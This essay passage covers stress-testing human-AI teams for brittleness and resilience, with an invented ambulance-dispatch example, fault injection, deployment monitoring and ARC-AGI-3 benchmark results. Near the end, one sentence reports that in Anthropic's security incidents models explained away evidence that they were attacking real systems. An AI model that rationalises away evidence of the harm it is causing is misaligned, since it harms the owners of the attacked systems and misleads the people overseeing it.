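Results from a more cautious formula would still depend on the tests resembling real use. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems with Hoeffding's inequality, which tends to overestimate the failure rate. In its standard form, 299 clean tests would put the upper limit on that rate at about 7% instead of 1%. Developers might then have to abandon models that are safe enough, as the paper acknowledges.

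### Stretching at the limits

*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) examines what happens outside the listed conditions. It starts from the premise that every system has finite resources and a changing environment, so it performs well only within a certain range, and events will sooner or later fall outside it. A brittle system then collapses, while others can stretch by bringing in new resources, methods and priorities, an ability Woods calls *graceful extensibility*. For example, after a major accident an emergency department may call in staff from home, move patients to other wards and postpone everything that can wait.

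Extensibility differs from robustness, which the Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* associates with anticipated hazards. A backup generator makes a hospital robust to power cuts but does not help if a supplier changes the labels on its drugs. Improving robustness can reduce extensibility. If a machine handles expected problems so well that the hospital halves its night staff, fewer people are available for an unexpected one.

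Joint Activity Testing plots performance against difficulty to show whether a human-machine pairing is brittle or extensible. The idea comes from materials engineering, where a tester loads a metal bar and records how far it stretches before it breaks. A brittle pairing's performance stays high and then drops suddenly, while a more extensible pairing may start lower but decline gradually. Performance before the drop doesn't indicate where the drop will come, so the tester has to go beyond the difficulty the designers planned for.

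Performance can also stay high while the capacity to handle further demands runs out. Woods calls the point where none is left *saturation* and considers the risk of reaching it the fundamental thing to measure. If two wards are both treating every patient on time, but one has three nurses free and the other has none, the second is much closer to failure. Similarly, an autopilot can hold an iced-up aircraft steady until the autopilot reaches its limit.

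Woods describes three ways systems become brittle. They may use up their responses faster than they can replace them. Their parts may work at cross-purposes, as when one ward holds back its empty beds while patients wait in the emergency department. Or people may keep to an old plan after new evidence contradicts it, as he argues NASA did before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

He also argues that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise, because staff quietly make up for the weaknesses. This claim is plausible, but it rests mainly on case studies, and researchers chose many of the cases because something had gone wrong. Such studies can show how hidden brittleness arises but not how common it is.

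### A stress test for people and machine

A tester can start by raising one source of difficulty, such as the number of patients or the speed of events, until performance clearly falls. The tester should define difficulty by something they control, not by which cases the machine got wrong, because those cases will change with every version of the machine.

The next step is to combine disturbances that the team can handle separately. Designers often plan for a missing sensor and for a sudden rush of work, but one may hide the signs of the other. Twenty disturbances make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Testers cannot try every combination, so they should start by combining disturbances that affect the same display, person or data source.

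People from outside the design team should write some of the scenarios. The designers' assumptions shape both the machine and the tests they write, so designers are likely to overlook the same situations in both. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) recommends field observation and interviews with practitioners to learn about the conditions of use, including how varied and complex situations can be. Night staff, maintenance workers and people who have used a rival product are good sources of scenarios. The tester should keep these scenarios secret from designers and participants, and use each one only once with each participant.

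The tester should switch the machine off partway through a task in some sessions and give it false data in others. Switching it off tests whether people can take over. Giving it false data also tests whether they notice a problem, which is often harder. The tester should also have people try these scenarios without the machine for comparison, because some may be too hard for anyone.

Besides counting right and wrong answers, the tester should record how long people take to notice that something is wrong, how long they then take to restore normal work, and how much capacity they have left at the worst point. Because people can notice a problem before they know what it is, Jalaeian and colleagues recommend that displays make unexpected events look different from expected ones.

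### An invented example

A hypothetical city with 60 ambulances is choosing between two versions of a dispatch program. The first assigns an ambulance to each call, and the dispatcher can cancel the assignment. The second suggests three ambulances, and the dispatcher chooses among them. The designers planned for up to 40 calls an hour. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how to read a test comparing the two versions, so they are not evidence that either is better.

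| Calls an hour | Reached in time, no program | Program assigns | Program suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 99% | 97% |
| 20 | 91% | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 82% | 97% | 91% |
| 40 | 66% | 94% | 84% |
| 50 | 48% | 51% | 74% |

Both versions average 88% over the five levels. The assigning version scores higher at every level the designers planned for, but between 40 and 50 calls its score falls by 43 percentage points, while the other version's falls by 10. The assigning version always sends the nearest free ambulance, which at 50 calls leaves whole districts without one. Dispatchers who choose for themselves hold a few ambulances back and ask neighbouring towns for help.

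The brittle version might still be the right choice. It reaches 0.6 more patients in time in an hour with 20 calls, but 11.5 fewer in an hour with 50. If these were the only two kinds of hour, it would reach more patients overall as long as fewer than about one hour in 20 had 50 calls. The city could also use automatic assignment up to 40 calls an hour and suggestions above that, but it would have to test the switch too, because it would happen when dispatchers were busiest.

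The testers then run disturbances at 40 calls an hour, when about 20 ambulances are normally free. In each cell, the first number is for the assigning version and the second for the suggesting version.

| Disturbance | Minutes to notice | Further minutes to recover | Fewest free ambulances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge closed, but still open on the program's map | 6 / 4 | 8 / 6 | 14 / 15 |
| Position signals lost, so the program estimates positions | 12 / 11 | 3 / 3 | 18 / 18 |
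| Both | 31 / 14 | 22 / 9 | 3 / 11 |
| Program switched off | 0 / 0 | 25 / 7 | 6 / 13 |

When only the bridge is closed, dispatchers soon see ambulances standing still on the map. When only the position signals are lost, the estimated positions are roughly right and little goes wrong. When both happen, the map shows ambulances crossing the closed bridge on schedule, and dispatchers find out when callers ring again to ask where the ambulance is. Testing each disturbance separately would not have revealed this problem.

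The last column matters if another emergency occurs. A bus crash that needs eight ambulances would be manageable with 11 free but not with three. The test is much better for finding weaknesses than for showing that none remain. Even if 12 teams tried each version and all of them eventually recovered, the failure rate could still be as high as 22% under the formula.

### What organisations learn after deployment

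Some problems appear only in real service. The Fyra V250 high-speed trains began running between Amsterdam and Brussels on 9 December 2012, after years of delays and testing. The operators withdrew all of them on 17 January 2013, after a series of failures and an incident in which ice tore a plate from the underside of one train. The railway had already cancelled the old service on the route, so passengers had no fallback. An organisation that introduces an AI system can preserve a fallback by keeping the old way of working available until the new one has been through a busy season and a few difficult days.

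Companies that run large digital services deliberately cause small failures in their live systems, a practice called fault injection. According to Woods, they accept such failures even during important periods, because unexpected events will keep occurring however well they plan. They review each failure soon afterwards, without assigning blame. The aim is for staff to practise skills that apply to many kinds of trouble, such as recognising an anomaly, coordinating with other teams and deciding which functions to protect.

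The published support Woods cites is all examples from practice, which do not measure how much fault injection reduces later failures. Fault injection also suits some kinds of work better than others. A web company can usually restore a page within seconds, whereas an ambulance service would have to use a simulator, or a drill in which a second team handles the real calls.

Monitoring should also cover the mix of cases. Using Bishop and Povyakalo's calculation, an organisation can work out a new limit on the failure rate whenever the mix changes, without repeating the old tests. If heatstroke calls rise from 0.2% to 10% of all calls, the dispatch service can see at once that its earlier assurance no longer holds. The service should also count the calls that fit none of its categories, since a rise in such calls may be the first sign of something new.

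The measures from the stress test are also worth tracking, including the fewest free ambulances in each shift and how long dispatchers took to notice known faults. Records of how operators behave may also help. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) studied how useful such data are for predicting whether operators will respond correctly to alarms. Such monitoring could easily become surveillance of staff, who might then hide the workarounds that the organisation most needs to know about. Reviews that don't assign blame offer some protection against this.

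The organisation should decide in advance what result would make it restrict or withdraw the machine. Woods warns that organisations under pressure can explain away evidence that contradicts their plans, and this is easier when nobody has written down a limit. If the service gets through 12 major incidents in a year without a failure, that is still weak evidence, equivalent to 12 clean tests.

### Two objections

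Critics can reasonably object that extensibility is too vague to measure. Researchers who compared Woods's theory with the records of the Fyra introduction found most of the patterns it predicted, but no measure of how much capacity the organisations had used or had left. They attributed this to the concept being new and not yet measurable. If testers can identify saturation only after a collapse, the concept can be used to explain failures but not to help prevent them.

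Particular workplaces often have good substitutes for a general measure, such as the number of free ambulances or empty beds, the fuel remaining, or the minutes left before a decision is due. These are easy to count, and they fall before performance does. They leave out less tangible resources, such as a dispatcher's knowledge of whom to ring in the next town. A tester can assess some of these by adding an unexpected task and seeing whether the team can take it on. These local measures are enough to compare two designs for the same workplace, but not to score a hospital and a railway on the same scale.

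The curves may also not predict performance beyond the test, although Morey and Rayo designed Joint Activity Testing partly to allow such extrapolation. A gentle slope up to 50 calls an hour is some reason to expect reasonable performance at 55, but a much weaker reason to expect it during a cyberattack, which is a different kind of challenge. Researchers could check whether the curves extrapolate by recording their predictions for several systems before deployment and comparing them with how people coped in later incidents.

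The other objection is that such tests may be unfair. A scenario fully surprises a team only once, and scenarios differ in difficulty, so a good result may reflect an easy scenario. Testers can largely avoid this problem by giving different teams the same scenarios, kept secret until the test, and comparing each result with how unaided people do on that scenario.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for testing AI, works in a similar way. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of actions an AI takes on each level with the number taken by people who are also new to the game. An AI scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as this human baseline. Some of the games are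 not public, so developers can't prepare for them.

Even with this careful scoring, comparisons were difficult because a model plays through a *harness*, the software that determines what it remembers and how it can act. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. Both scores are correct, but they measure different combinations of model and harness. A buyer should therefore test the complete product, with the memory settings and tools that the staff will have.

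### Whether people still have the advantage in new situations

The traditional argument for keeping a person in the system is that people can handle situations the machine was not built for. The expert systems of the 1980s could apply only the rules they had, and the flight-planning program could not account for an uncertain forecast. The evidence from 2026 is much less favourable to people.

In March, the best score on the non-public ARC-AGI-3 games was 0.51%. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78% by July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Some of the early weakness came from the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's scores tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with an adapter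 from its provider. Given a suitable harness, current AI can therefore work out unfamiliar rules at least as efficiently as people who are new to them.

In Zeng and colleagues' harness, the model writes its theory of the game as a program, tests the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and revises the program when they fail. Unlike Dekker and Woods's literal-minded machine, a system that checks its own predictions can detect when its picture of the world is wrong, at least when the evidence reaches it.

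The games are much more forgiving than most workplaces. A player can try an action to see what it does, but doing that with a drug pump would be unsafe. Zeng and colleagues also reran games with poor scores using a stronger model and kept the better result, which is impossible in a real emergency. Most importantly, the player knows that the situation is new, whereas the difficulty in the ambulance example was realising that anything had changed.

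Capable models can still fail at this. In Anthropic's security incidents, models explained away evidence that they were attacking real systems. A9's poor route and the Columbia accident suggest that people do this too, so the incidents do not prove a human advantage, but they show that a high score on unfamiliar games is not enough reason to remove the person.

These results compare AI alone with people alone, but an organisation also needs to know how well the two work together. It can find out by adding an AI-only condition, run in a simulator, to the stress test. If the AI recovers from the outsiders' scenarios as well by itself as with a dispatcher, the usual argument for having the dispatcher is weak, although the city may still want someone who can answer for the decisions.

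If the dispatcher makes a difference, the tester should find out why. The dispatcher may often have access to more information rather than reason better. A dispatcher who calls the crew at the closed bridge learns something that could not be inferred from false map positions. The program could learn it too if the designers let it call the crew.
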